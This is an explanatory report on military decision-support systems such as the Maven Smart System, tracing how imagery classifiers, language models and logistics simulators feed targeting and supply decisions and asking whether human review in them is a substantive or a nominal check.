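# Military decision-support systems that combine language models, imagery classifiers and logistics simulators, and what "human in the loop" means in them

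## What these systems are and where people decide in them

A military decision-support system is software that gathers data and proposes assessments, targets or plans, which a person may accept, change or reject. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such software to the 1970s, and the early versions relied on decision trees that specialists wrote by hand. Current versions learn from data and combine several kinds of model. An imagery classifier marks and labels objects in satellite or drone pictures. A language model, trained on large amounts of text, answers questions, summarises reports and drafts plans. A logistics simulator estimates whether fuel, ammunition and transport can sustain a plan, and where shortages would arise. The main American platform is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir largely built.

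The United States used AI tools in Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. On 11 March, after American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command, said in a video about the tools that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", what not to shoot and when to shoot. He added that the software could reduce work that used to take hours or days to seconds. Cooper did not identify the systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026).

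His command had made the same promise before the war. In 2023 its chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Fox News that there must always be a human in the loop who makes the final decision (*Pentagon moving to ensure human control*). Cooper repeated at a briefing on 16 April 2026 that humans are "always in the loop", according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). President Trump gave *Time* magazine a similar assurance that month, according to Good Morning America (2026). Other commanders are more open to letting AI decide. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) quotes Admiral Frank Bradley, head of U.S. Special Operations Command, who can see a future in which AI determines what to hit, provided people are confident it will deliver violence only where they intend.

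Read literally, Cooper's statement is fairly modest: a person approves each attack. It leaves open whether that person could catch a mistake.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, as usually defined, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), written for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, uses this definition. The definition does not require AI, and Georgia Tech (2026) traces weapons with some degree of autonomy back to nineteenth-century naval mines, which exploded on contact.

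People also decide what autonomous weapons may attack, but they do so earlier and in general terms, by setting a target profile, an area and a time limit. With decision support, a person decides about a particular building or vehicle. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack the civilian unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that efforts to reduce the risk of decision support must centre on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard its output.

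The distinction is less clear in practice than on paper. The American Patriot air-defence system, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire at a detected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires on its own. The same equipment can fall on either side of the distinction, depending on its settings and its crew's orders.

The line also blurs as fewer steps separate a recommendation from an attack. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a speech that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave at a Palantir conference on 12 March 2026. Stanley said that commanders who once consulted eight or nine systems could now identify a target, choose how to strike it and start the strike from one system, by clicking on a screen. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how this works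 for artillery. Once a person approves, Maven sends the target information and fire orders to the units that will shoot, through a direct link to the system that commands the guns. People no longer have to copy data by hand from one system to another, which is slow and introduces errors. But everyone who copied the data could also have questioned it, and without them, the person who approves has to catch problems that several people might have caught.

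According to Blanchard and Bruun, at worst the operator passively approves whatever appears, and the support system becomes in effect an autonomous weapon. Stanley's speech does not show that Maven has reached that point. He was describing an interface at its maker's conference, and clicks on a screen reveal little about the reviews that precede them. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes Maven as a platform hosting many tools that perform or assist with separate tasks, not as an algorithm that turns raw data into a finished, approved target.

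### The targeting cycle

Those tasks belong to the targeting cycle, which runs from finding a possible target, through verifying and approving it, to attacking it and assessing the result. American joint doctrine divides the cycle into six phases (Joint Chiefs of Staff, *JP 3-60*, 2018). The table gives each phase's official name and describes, in plain words, the decisions people make in it.

| Phase | What happens | What a person decides |
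|---|---|---|
| 1. End state and commander's objectives | The commander sets out what the operation should achieve | Which results to seek, and within what limits |
| 2. Target development and prioritization | Analysts find, study, verify and rank possible targets | What an object is, whether it is a valid target, and how high it ranks |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Staff match targets with weapons and estimate the damage | Which weapon to propose, and what harm to civilians to expect |
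| 4. Commander's decision and force assignment | The commander considers the proposals and assigns units | Whether to attack, and with which force |
| 5. Mission planning and force execution | Units plan the attack and carry it out | Whether to go ahead, hold off or abort |
| 6. Assessment | Analysts judge the effect | Whether the attack worked, and whether to repeat it |

Cooper's "final decisions" presumably fall in phase 4 or 5, though he did not say which. Either way, they depend on judgments made in phase 2, when a person or software classified the object. Blanchard and Bruun place most current and near-future uses of AI in target identification, mission execution and assessment, and regard support for setting the overall aims as still largely an aspiration. They also observe that a tool that ranks targets affects which ones its user sees and concentrates on. An officer at the end of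 the chain can refuse a target on the screen, but cannot weigh a report of civilians nearby if a filter removed it two days earlier.

Some human decisions prohibit attacks. A no-strike list names protected places and organisations. Under NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), a doctrine since replaced, the alliance's governing council designates them. Germany added a note that entries can be listed for policy as well as legal reasons, so attacking one does not always break the law. Whoever maintains the list therefore makes a targeting decision, possibly months before any attack. During targeting, military lawyers advise the commander, who decides whether to take their advice.

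How much time these people have depends on the kind of targeting. Deliberate targeting deals with targets planned in advance, and dynamic targeting with targets that appear during operations, which the Australian Defence Force's *ADDP 3.14 Targeting* (2009) calls targets of opportunity. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* warns against equating dynamic targets with moving ones, because planners can handle most mobile targets deliberately, and a building becomes a dynamic target if its importance emerges too late to be included in the plan.

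For American aircraft, deliberate targeting takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the day's missions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco set out the official timetable, in which staff develop and rank targets between 60 and 36 hours before execution, and choose weapons and allocate aircraft between 48 and 18 hours before. Much of the work is coordination, because every aircraft needs a crew, a refuelling plan, radio frequencies and perhaps an escort. Software could therefore shorten the cycle considerably by speeding up coordination, without reducing the time people spend checking what a target is. It could also shorten the cycle by reducing that checking time, and the total length alone would not show which had happened.

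Dynamic targeting compresses the work into five steps within phase 5: find, fix, track, target and engage. Someone detects a possible target, establishes its location and identity, keeps it in view, selects a weapon and obtains approval, and attacks. People decide what the target is at the "fix" step and whether to attack it at the "target" step, and the crew may still hold fire at the "engage" step. In a reservation to the 2016 NATO doctrine, Italy held that only dynamic targeting always requires positive identification during execution. For a planned target, an identification from an earlier phase may therefore suffice, and the person who makes the final decision may be relying on an identification made days earlier.

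Operational planning follows similar steps on a larger scale. The commander receives a mission and gives guidance. Staff officers develop several courses of action, each a complete option for carrying out the mission, and compare them. The commander chooses one, perhaps with changes, and issues the order. People make decisions at each step. The early decision about which options to develop limits the commander's choice, since a commander will seldom choose an option that nobody drafted.

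Supply plans come up for approval in the same way. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose that Maven keep a constantly updated draft of an ammunition order for a commander to review and send. Today the order depends on artillery units' stock reports, which have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. The Army is trying to improve the reports, but a draft order would look finished even if the reports behind it were poor.

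### In the loop, on the loop, and a test for the check

Three phrases describe how much a machine can do without a person. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each action, as a Patriot crew does in manual mode. With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as when a Patriot crew supervises auto-fire. With a human *out* of the loop, nobody takes part in the individual action, as with a contact mine.

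These labels specify who must take which action, but not how well the person in the loop can judge. Critics at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, who fears that approval could become "a mere formality" because people rely on the machine's output.

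The working test in what follows takes up both worries. It is this report's own, a yardstick for reading evidence and no part of law or doctrine. A human review counts as a *substantive check* if it can detect the system's errors and stop an action because of them. For that, the reviewer needs:

- information that the system did not supply;
- enough time to use it;
- the competence to judge;
- the authority to refuse.

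An approval that the rules require but that has little chance of detecting an error is a *nominal check*.

The requirement for outside information is the least obvious of the four. Suppose a classifier labels a warehouse as a barracks, and the reviewer sees the same picture with the label already on it. However careful and senior the reviewer is, the review is not really independent of the system. A recent report from someone who has seen the building, or a second analyst who looks at the picture without the label, would provide an independent check. The conditions also work only together, so an expert with good sources but only forty seconds is no better placed than a novice with an hour.

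A record of actual refusals is evidence that the conditions hold, but the number of refusals is hard to interpret. If there are no refusals, the proposals may have been excellent, or nobody may have checked them. A reviewer can also refuse many proposals and still miss most of the wrong ones. If 50 of 1,000 proposals were wrong and a reviewer refused 50 at random, the reviewer would catch two or three of the wrong ones on average. A better measure is the share of wrong proposals that reviewers stopped, which requires someone to find out afterwards which proposals were wrong.

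A reviewer who meets all four conditions can still make two opposite errors. *Automation bias* is accepting a machine's advice when the available evidence shows it is wrong, and *algorithm aversion* is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Writers on military AI often use "automation bias" for any heavy reliance on software, but the term does not apply when the advice is correct or when the reviewer has no other evidence. The distinction affects the remedy, because training may help an officer who ignores a contrary report, but an officer who never receives one needs to be given it.

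Time is the condition under most pressure, because armed forces buy these systems in large part for speed. Much of the thinking goes back to the American colonel John Boyd, whose *OODA loop* describes decision-making in conflict as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Decision-support software helps mainly with the first two steps, according to Wood and colleagues, and can then generate and rank options for the third.

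### The kinds of evidence, and secrecy

No single kind of evidence covers all four conditions. Manuals and company documentation describe where an approval sits in the software, but rarely what people do there. Component tests give error rates, but only on data the testers chose. Laws, directives and contracts set out what a reviewer must do, and theory explains why a commander might want the reviewer to hurry. Experiments come closest to measuring automation bias, because the experimenter knows the right answer and can plant a wrong one, but they don't reproduce wartime conditions. In exercises, real staffs use real software, but no lives are at stake. Wartime records cover decisions with lives at stake, but consist mostly of totals and testimony. Investigations give the most detail about a single decision, but they start from attacks that went wrong, so they miss strikes that an alert reviewer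 prevented.

Secrecy limits the public evidence on all of this. The American services' joint manual on dynamic targeting, where the time for review is shortest, has restricted distribution. Its public web page, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), gives the title and a one-sentence description. The Pentagon official who told AP that the aim is to find and strike targets faster would speak only anonymously. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who had direct access to Maven, say that classification limits what they know about the systems now in use, and Wood and colleagues admit to "educated guesswork" about the more secret ones. Declassification would not fill every gap, because some of the records may never have existed. If nobody tracked the harm that attacks did to civilians, researchers cannot count the errors that reviewers let through.

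## How an image becomes a proposed target

Public sources describe the Maven Smart System in enough detail to follow one detection from the sensor to the order to strike. The fullest account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. It draws partly on demonstrations by the Pentagon and Palantir, and partly on documents that Palantir has not published, so outsiders cannot check the parts based on those documents. An Army targeting officer describes the staff's work in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) draws on interviews with soldiers and contractors who developed the platform.

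### From drone video to a targeting platform

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in April 2017. It produced the Maven Smart System, a software platform that receives data from other parts of the programme, including its imagery classifiers.

The programme started because American drones filmed far more than analysts could watch. Its first chief, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, proposed using AI to pick out objects in the video. For an early demonstration, a startup trained a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. Cukor next wanted a digital map with a dot that a user could click to get coordinates for an attack, according to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview with the journalist Katrina Manson about her book on the project. This was a big change of purpose, because a wrong label with coordinates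 attached can send a missile to the wrong place instead of wasting an analyst's time.

Cukor had hoped that Google would build the map, but after employees protested in 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract. Its algorithms supported work in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book. The Maven team then kept using the algorithms, while another company maintained them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020. Cukor took the map to Palantir, whose prototype became the Maven Smart System. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, began testing the system for targeting in 2020.

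A five-year contract in May 2024 extended the Maven platform to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that every combatant command had licences by early 2026. The platform reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a Pentagon official, said it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands that October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

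These figures don't measure how many people review targets. The Pentagon is also finding uses for Maven in supply, readiness and budgeting, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, and a budget analyst with an account counts as a user.

In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the military to make Maven a programme of record, an approved acquisition programme with its own place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) quotes his reason as "stable funding and resourcing". Eight days before the deadline, Harper reported the order but did not report that it had been carried out. The new status secures money for the platform but does not by itself change how people review targets.

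### The path of one detection

Suppose a satellite photographs a lorry beside a farmhouse. The lorry is carrying irrigation pipes, and from above it looks rather like a missile launcher. The table traces the image through Maven. The last column lists checks that staff could make at each step, whether or not they do in practice.

| Step | What the software produces | What the person sees | What the person could check independently |
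|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds arrive | One map that combines many sources | Symbols and images on the map | Who collected each report, when and how |
| A classifier processes the image | A position, a label and a score | A yellow box around the lorry | The same image without the box |
| An analyst validates the label | A detection to accept or reject | The box and the surrounding image | Another type of sensor, or someone who knows the farm |
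| The detection becomes a target record | An entry to rank among others | A position and a type of target | The original image and its date |
| The software ranks weapons | Options by time, distance and fuel | A comparison of units that could strike | The unit's own report, and a separate estimate of civilian harm |
| A person orders the strike | A message to the unit that will fire | A request, and later video of the result | A new look at the lorry before the attack |

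### Combining the feeds

Maven drew on 179 data sources at U.S. Central Command in 2024, according to reporting by Manson that CSIS cites. CSIS adds that, according to people in the industry, the number has since grown a good deal. Platforms like Maven combine sources such as drone video, intercepted signals, documents and several kinds of radar, including synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from radar echoes and so works at night and through cloud.

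Before Maven, analysts sometimes had to collect printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor said in 2026 that his people had spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Those figures sound like a rough estimate, but Maven does make gathering data easier. An analyst who doubts the satellite picture of the lorry can look for a radar image of the same place on the same screen.

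Data fusion means combining reports from several sources into one estimate of what is where. The software has to convert the reports to the same coordinates and times, decide which ones concern the same object, and combine those. Matching can introduce a serious error. If a classifier mistakes a lorry for a launcher, and a drone films a real launcher on a nearby road an hour later, the software might treat the two as one vehicle that moved. The analyst would then see a single target that looks well documented, although half the evidence comes from a different vehicle.

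Agreement between sources is the strongest evidence when the sources are independent. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the lorry is a launcher, which is odds of 1 to 9. A report then arrives that would be four times as likely if the lorry were a launcher as if it were not. It multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, or about 31 percent. Three independent reports of that strength would multiply the original odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, to 64 to 9, or about 88 percent.

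Now suppose that all three reports come from one intercepted phone call. One feed carries the call, another an intelligence summary that quotes it, and the third a marker that an officer placed on the map after reading the summary. The summary and the marker would exist whether the caller was right or wrong, so they add no evidence, and the probability stays at 31 percent. A map could still show three sources in agreement, and a reviewer who counted them separately would be far too confident.

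Feeds from different origins can also share a weakness. One classifier may mislabel two satellite images for the same reason. A painted decoy can fool two cameras, while a heat sensor might expose it. CSIS gives the number of sources but not how many are independent, and does not say whether the map shows which reports have a common origin.

Tracing a report to its origin may also require a security clearance. Probasco explains that Maven can restrict data by a user's role and clearance, which lets American forces share a map with allies. Under these restrictions, a reviewer could see the marker by the farmhouse without having access to the phone call it was based on.

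### How a classifier labels an object, and what its score means

To train an imagery classifier, people draw boxes around objects in many images and name what is in each box. The model then produces its own boxes and labels for these images, which are mostly wrong at the start. Training software measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it, repeating this many thousands of times. A common measure of error is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the score the model gave to the correct label. The penalty is about 0.1 if the correct label scored 0.9, and 2.3 if it scored only 0.1, so confident mistakes cause the largest adjustments. Developers then test the model on labelled images they kept out of the training.

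The model can learn any feature that separates one class from another in the training images, including the background. If most of the launchers stood on sand, it may do badly in snow. Manson told Bateman that in the first weeks of the war in Ukraine, Maven's algorithms were not suited to snow or tanks, and that the Americans gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the models overnight.

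The confidence score comes from the same calculation. In one common design, the model gives each possible label a raw score *z*, and the software converts it to a confidence score *p* = e^*z* / (sum of e^*z* over all labels), so that the confidence scores add up to 1. For the farm lorry, raw scores of 3 for "launcher", 1 for "lorry" and 0 for "bus" become roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

A score of 0.84 means that the image fits the model's pattern for launchers better than its patterns for lorries and buses. It can be read as an 84 percent chance that the object is a launcher only if the developers have calibrated the score, which means checking that about 84 percent of detections with that score are correct. The model also has to divide the total score among the labels it has. If it has no label for lorries carrying pipes, it may give a high score to the closest label.

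Even good calibration can fail in a new place. In a test with 1,000 launchers and 1,000 ordinary lorries, a classifier might flag 90 percent of the launchers and 5 percent of the lorries. That gives 900 correct detections and 50 false ones, so 95 percent of its detections are right. The military then uses it in a valley with 10 launchers and 1,000 lorries. At the same rates, it flags 9 launchers and 50 lorries, so only 15 percent of its detections are right. To judge a detection there, an analyst needs to know how common launchers are in that valley, which the image cannot show.

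The software usually hides detections that score below a threshold set by its developers or users. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed objects, which might include a launcher or a family in a farmyard. Reviewers can reject a false alarm because the software shows it to them, but they can find a missed object only by searching the whole image, which is the work the classifier was supposed to save.

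People also miss things, though not always the same things a classifier misses. Kraus recounts a raid in which a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. This is one anecdote from a period when more than half of Maven's detections were wrong, but it suggests that a person and a classifier together can find more than either alone.

Neither CSIS nor the Field Artillery Association's article mentions whether analysts see the confidence score. CSIS describes only a yellow box with a label. If that is all the screen shows, a detection that barely passed the threshold looks the same as one with a score of 0.99.

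### Accepting the label

The 18th Airborne Corps used a set of Maven satellite-image classifiers called Broad Area Surveillance-Targeting. After a satellite passes over an area, a classifier processes the image, and the detections appear on Maven's map for the whole staff at once. Analysts accept or reject them. The staff then compare the detections with guidance the commander has already approved, which covers the most valuable types of target, how accurate and recent the information must be, and how to attack each type.

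"Validation" covers two judgments: whether the object is a launcher, and whether the launcher is a proper target. An analyst who accepts the label has not approved an attack, but the people who make the second judgment may well treat the first as settled. Showing the detection to everyone at once gives more people a chance to object, but they all see the same box on the same image, and each may assume that someone else has checked it.

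The analysts' answers also help train later versions of the classifiers. This should improve the classifiers if the answers are right. An analyst who hurriedly accepts a lorry carrying pipes as a launcher gives the next version a wrong example. In an exercise, the organisers know where they parked the launchers and can correct the mistake, but in a war perhaps nobody can.

How carefully analysts look is hard to establish. One officer in Manson's book described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That could be a nominal check or a competent analyst working through clear pictures of a column of tanks. Analysts may also have little time. According to Probasco, Army leaders have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If a team of 20 divided them equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, or less if two people had to look at the same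 target.

Some users did overrule the software. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and had worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. This is the best evidence in these accounts of a substantive check, since the users spotted an error and had the authority to act on it. But company engineers worked beside them at exercises and on deployments, and most of Maven's 100,000 users are unlikely to get that help. For wider use, the Army is preparing a standard eight-hour course for operators, according to *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (U.S. Army). That may be enough time to learn the interface, but telling a launcher from a lorry in a radar image takes specialist skill.

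### From target record to strike order

Accepted detections go to a part of Maven called Target Workbench, where they are ranked by priority. The record passed on can contain much less than the analyst saw. According to Kraus, in 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps sent Ukraine "points of interest", which often contained an elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location. A recipient can use these to tell how old the information is and send a drone to look, but cannot re-examine the image. Age matters a great deal for a lorry, which may have left since, and it also matters for a building, because people may have started using it for something else.

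Maven's map also marks friendly forces and no-strike sites such as schools and hospitals. These marks are useful warnings, but a missing mark means only that nobody has listed the place, and a farmhouse is unlikely to be on any list.

Next, the software searches for a way to attack the target. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user selects a detected target and compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* adds ammunition type and the position of friendly troops to these factors, but it is a less reliable account and gives no source for many of its details.

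The order of the list depends on which factors count and how heavily. Suppose one aircraft can reach the lorry in six minutes with a large bomb, and another in twenty minutes with a small missile. A ranking by time puts the bomb first, even though the missile would be less dangerous to anyone in the farmhouse. CSIS says that Maven brings information about civilian populations into the same interface, but does not list civilian harm among the factors in the ranking. The targeting cycle requires staff to estimate that harm at some point, and they may do so separately. An officer can also phone the unit to confirm its fuel and weapons. None of this checks whether the lorry was labelled correctly, because the software would rank the weapons in the same way if the lorry were carrying only pipes.

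In the demonstrations, the user who picks the weapon can then order the strike. A real headquarters involves more people. Probasco explains that Maven sends requests up the chain of command for approval and that sensitive targets go through an additional review. At an exercise in January 2023, the 18th Airborne Corps showed that it could complete that review within two hours. The officer who reports this counts it as a success and does not describe what the reviewers examined.

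After the attack, users watch the result through the same kinds of feed used to find the target. Video of a burning vehicle confirms a hit but does little to show that the vehicle was a launcher, unless someone looks for further signs, such as missile fuel exploding. If nobody does, a lorry mistaken for a launcher may be recorded as a destroyed launcher, and the mistake will never be counted in any error rate.

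### What the demonstrations leave out

In CSIS's description of the demonstrations, the process runs smoothly from detection to strike. The description includes no false labels, contradictory feeds, objections from a lawyer, jammed data links, or tired analysts with several hundred detections still to review. These gaps are not surprising, because a demonstration is meant to explain what a product can do. It can establish that Maven has a way to reject a detection. Finding out how often analysts use it, and how long they look before deciding, would require records from real headquarters.

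CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It bases this on the platform's features, particularly that people can validate the labels, but doesn't measure how well they do this. The best-known result it cites, that about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000, is about speed and staffing. To test rigour, researchers could plant errors and compare how many get past a team with Maven and a team without it.

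Manson takes the opposite view. According to GZERO Media (2026), she argues that the process now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to verify or cross-check. She bases her reporting on hundreds of interviews, which are a good way to learn what users worry about but do not measure their errors either.

Both views are compatible with Cukor's complaint about the 97 percent, since commanders can use the time saved to check each target or to attack more of them. CSIS reports that American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what was possible before, but does not say how long anyone spent checking them.

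## How language models and logistics simulators produce plans

Much of a headquarters' work is reading and writing, which imagery classifiers don't do. Defense officials say that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day, according to Terrill, and the Marine Corps now files its situation reports through a Maven application. No staff could read that much, so language models search and condense it. They can also draft courses of action for a commander. A logistics simulator is better suited than a language model to calculate whether the forces have the fuel, shells and lorries to carry out a draft.

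### What the language model adds

A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation of what came before. On its own it has no access to a live map or a stock count, so developers let it call other software. They describe each function the model may use, such as a search for units by position and ammunition. When an officer asks a question, the model writes a request in a fixed format, an ordinary program runs it, and the model writes an answer from the result.

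An officer might type, "Which batteries near the river can fire tomorrow?" The model could turn this into a search for artillery batteries within 20 kilometres of the river that have at least one shell. Even if the database is accurate, the answer could be misleading, because a battery with four shells left can hardly fire for a day. The officer is unlikely to notice this from the answer alone, but could correct the search in seconds if the screen also showed it.

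Language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action, Sean Batir told Manson. Batir was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery, until he left government in 2025. According to CSIS, the models can also take in thousands of detections from the classifiers and find patterns over time. An unnamed official at the geospatial agency credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. Neither figure comes with a baseline, and "speed" could mean the time spent on one target or the number of targets in a day.

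The BBC's sources, cited in TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, said that data from satellite and drone imagery went to Anthropic's language model Claude and to other models, which helped identify possible military targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors.

A one-page summary omits a lot. It might reduce 3,000 detections to the sentence "Launcher activity around the farm has doubled this week." That could mean twice as many launchers, twice as many satellite passes over the same launchers, or a lower classifier threshold. To tell these apart, the superior officer needs the number of passes and the threshold as well as the detections.

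### Palantir's tools and the models behind them

Maven uses language models through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS describes three of the platform's tools, based on unpublished Palantir documentation. With Maven Threads, users upload documents and ask for analyses of them. Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants with access to an organisation's own information and software. Maven Logic lets people build, test and release functions that use a language model, without writing code. A policy library, also run by a language model, helps staff handle requests to share intelligence with allies.

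The tools differ in how far a mistake can spread. A bad summary in Threads affects only the person who asked for it, unless they forward it. A function built in Logic can serve many people, so if it misreads one format for map coordinates, all of its users will get the same wrong position and won't find the error by comparing results with each other.

Palantir's demonstrations suggest how planners might use such tools. In a 2023 demonstration of features then still planned, an analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions, receives proposed courses of action and advances parts of the plan from the same screen. A March 2026 company blog post describes an agent, a program in which a language model carries out several steps and calls other software. The agent receives detections from drone sensors and recommends what to do next. Like the Pentagon's targeting demonstrations, neither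 the 2023 demonstration nor the blog post shows how staffs use the tools.

Claude supplied Maven's language functions until 2026. On 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", following a dispute over limits on their military use. Several people familiar with the matter said Claude had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said soon afterwards that Claude had "already been replaced", with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

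Sankar said the replacements were models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with "open-weight" models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which customers can run on their own machines (Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). His list covers the whole department, so it does not show which model now runs Threads or Agent Studio. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton) reports that the Corps had already ruled out Claude for its part of Maven in March. Marines therefore probably had a different model from other Maven users for several months, or none.

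Sankar has a commercial reason to present the change as painless. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such models are not "just plug and play". An analyst who had learned which questions Claude answered badly would also have to learn this again for its successor, and any tests of the old model would need to be repeated on the new one.

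### Simulators and optimisers

A logistics simulator does bookkeeping for the future. It starts with the stock at each place, subtracts what the unit will consume and adds what the available transport can deliver. For one unit and one kind of supply, the rule is:

stock tomorrow = stock today − consumption + deliveries

The simulator forecasts a shortage for the first day when the unit needs more than it has. In an example with invented numbers, an artillery battalion reports having 600 shells and plans to fire 400 a day for three days. Four lorries each deliver 50 shells every evening.

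| Day | Shells in the morning | Shells needed | Left after firing | Evening delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 400 | None, and 200 short | 200, too late |

The guns run out of ammunition halfway through the third day. A full simulator repeats this calculation for many units and supplies at once, and includes the connections between them. For example, lorries burn fuel that other lorries have to bring. If a bridge closes and the round trip takes two days instead of one, the same lorries deliver half as much each day.

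The simulator can also account for chance. If each evening's convoy has an 80 percent chance of arriving, the simulator runs the plan thousands of times, drawing each convoy's outcome at random. The battalion runs short on day 2 in about 20 percent of runs, because the first convoy failed, and on day 3 in the rest.

A simulator estimates what will happen if the staff follow a given plan, whereas an optimiser searches for the plan that does best on some measure within stated limits. For example, an optimiser could find the smallest number of lorries, *n*, that keeps the guns firing for three days. The battalion needs 1,200 shells, has 600, and can use only the first two deliveries. Each lorry brings 50 shells per delivery, so 600 + 2 × 50*n* must be at least 1,200, which requires six lorries. If the staff have only four, the optimiser can instead find the highest steady rate of fire, about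 333 shells a day.

Both answers are correct, but using six lorries means taking two from another unit, while keeping to 333 shells a day means leaving some targets alone. Someone has to choose which question to put to the optimiser, and that choice is already part of the command decision.

An optimal plan can also be fragile. With six lorries, the guns fire their last shell just as the third day ends, so if one convoy were late, they would run out of shells early. Running the optimiser's plan through a simulator with random delays would expose this.

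A language model can connect staff to the imagery classifier and the logistics simulator. For example, it can turn an officer's question, such as "Can the battalion hold out until Thursday?", into inputs for a simulation and describe the result in a sentence. The officer doesn't have to learn the simulator's controls, but may never see the assumptions behind the forecast, such as that the battalion would fire 400 shells a day.

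### A proposal for artillery ammunition

In a July 2026 study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco proposed two uses of decision support for planning. They write that these solutions "do not exist", although some of the capabilities may be in development.

The first case is ammunition resupply, which has four steps. Maven helps the Army's artillery fire faster, so the guns will run out of ammunition sooner unless resupply speeds up too.

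The staff first forecast how much ammunition the guns will need, based on the planned targets, the pace of operations and the enemy's situation. Maven already holds the targets. Linking it to the supply forecast would save work, but errors in the target list would then carry over into the forecast. If a fifth of the launchers on the list were really farm lorries, the Army would transport shells to fire at those lorries.

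Each unit then reports its stock, rate of use and expected needs for the next 24 to 72 hours. These reports have a poor reputation. LOG TAK, an Army software project, aims to make them digital, which should remove copying errors and delays but will not help if a battery under fire has had no time to count its shells.

In the third step, planners check the figures, find out what each supply point has and write the order, largely by hand. For this step, the study proposes a constantly updated draft order that a commander reviews and sends.

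The last step is a distribution plan, with vehicles, routes and the agreement of the commanders whose areas the lorries will cross. The study proposes a live route map and the kind of scheduling software that parcel companies use. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge that UPS does not deliver off-road or under fire, and the Army is funding research on delivery in those conditions.

Software is expected to produce a delivery plan in minutes. As in targeting, staff could use the time saved to act sooner or to check the plan more carefully. The risks listed in the study include pressure to cut people and time, and the belief that the system "already cross-checks everything", both of which make extra checking less likely.

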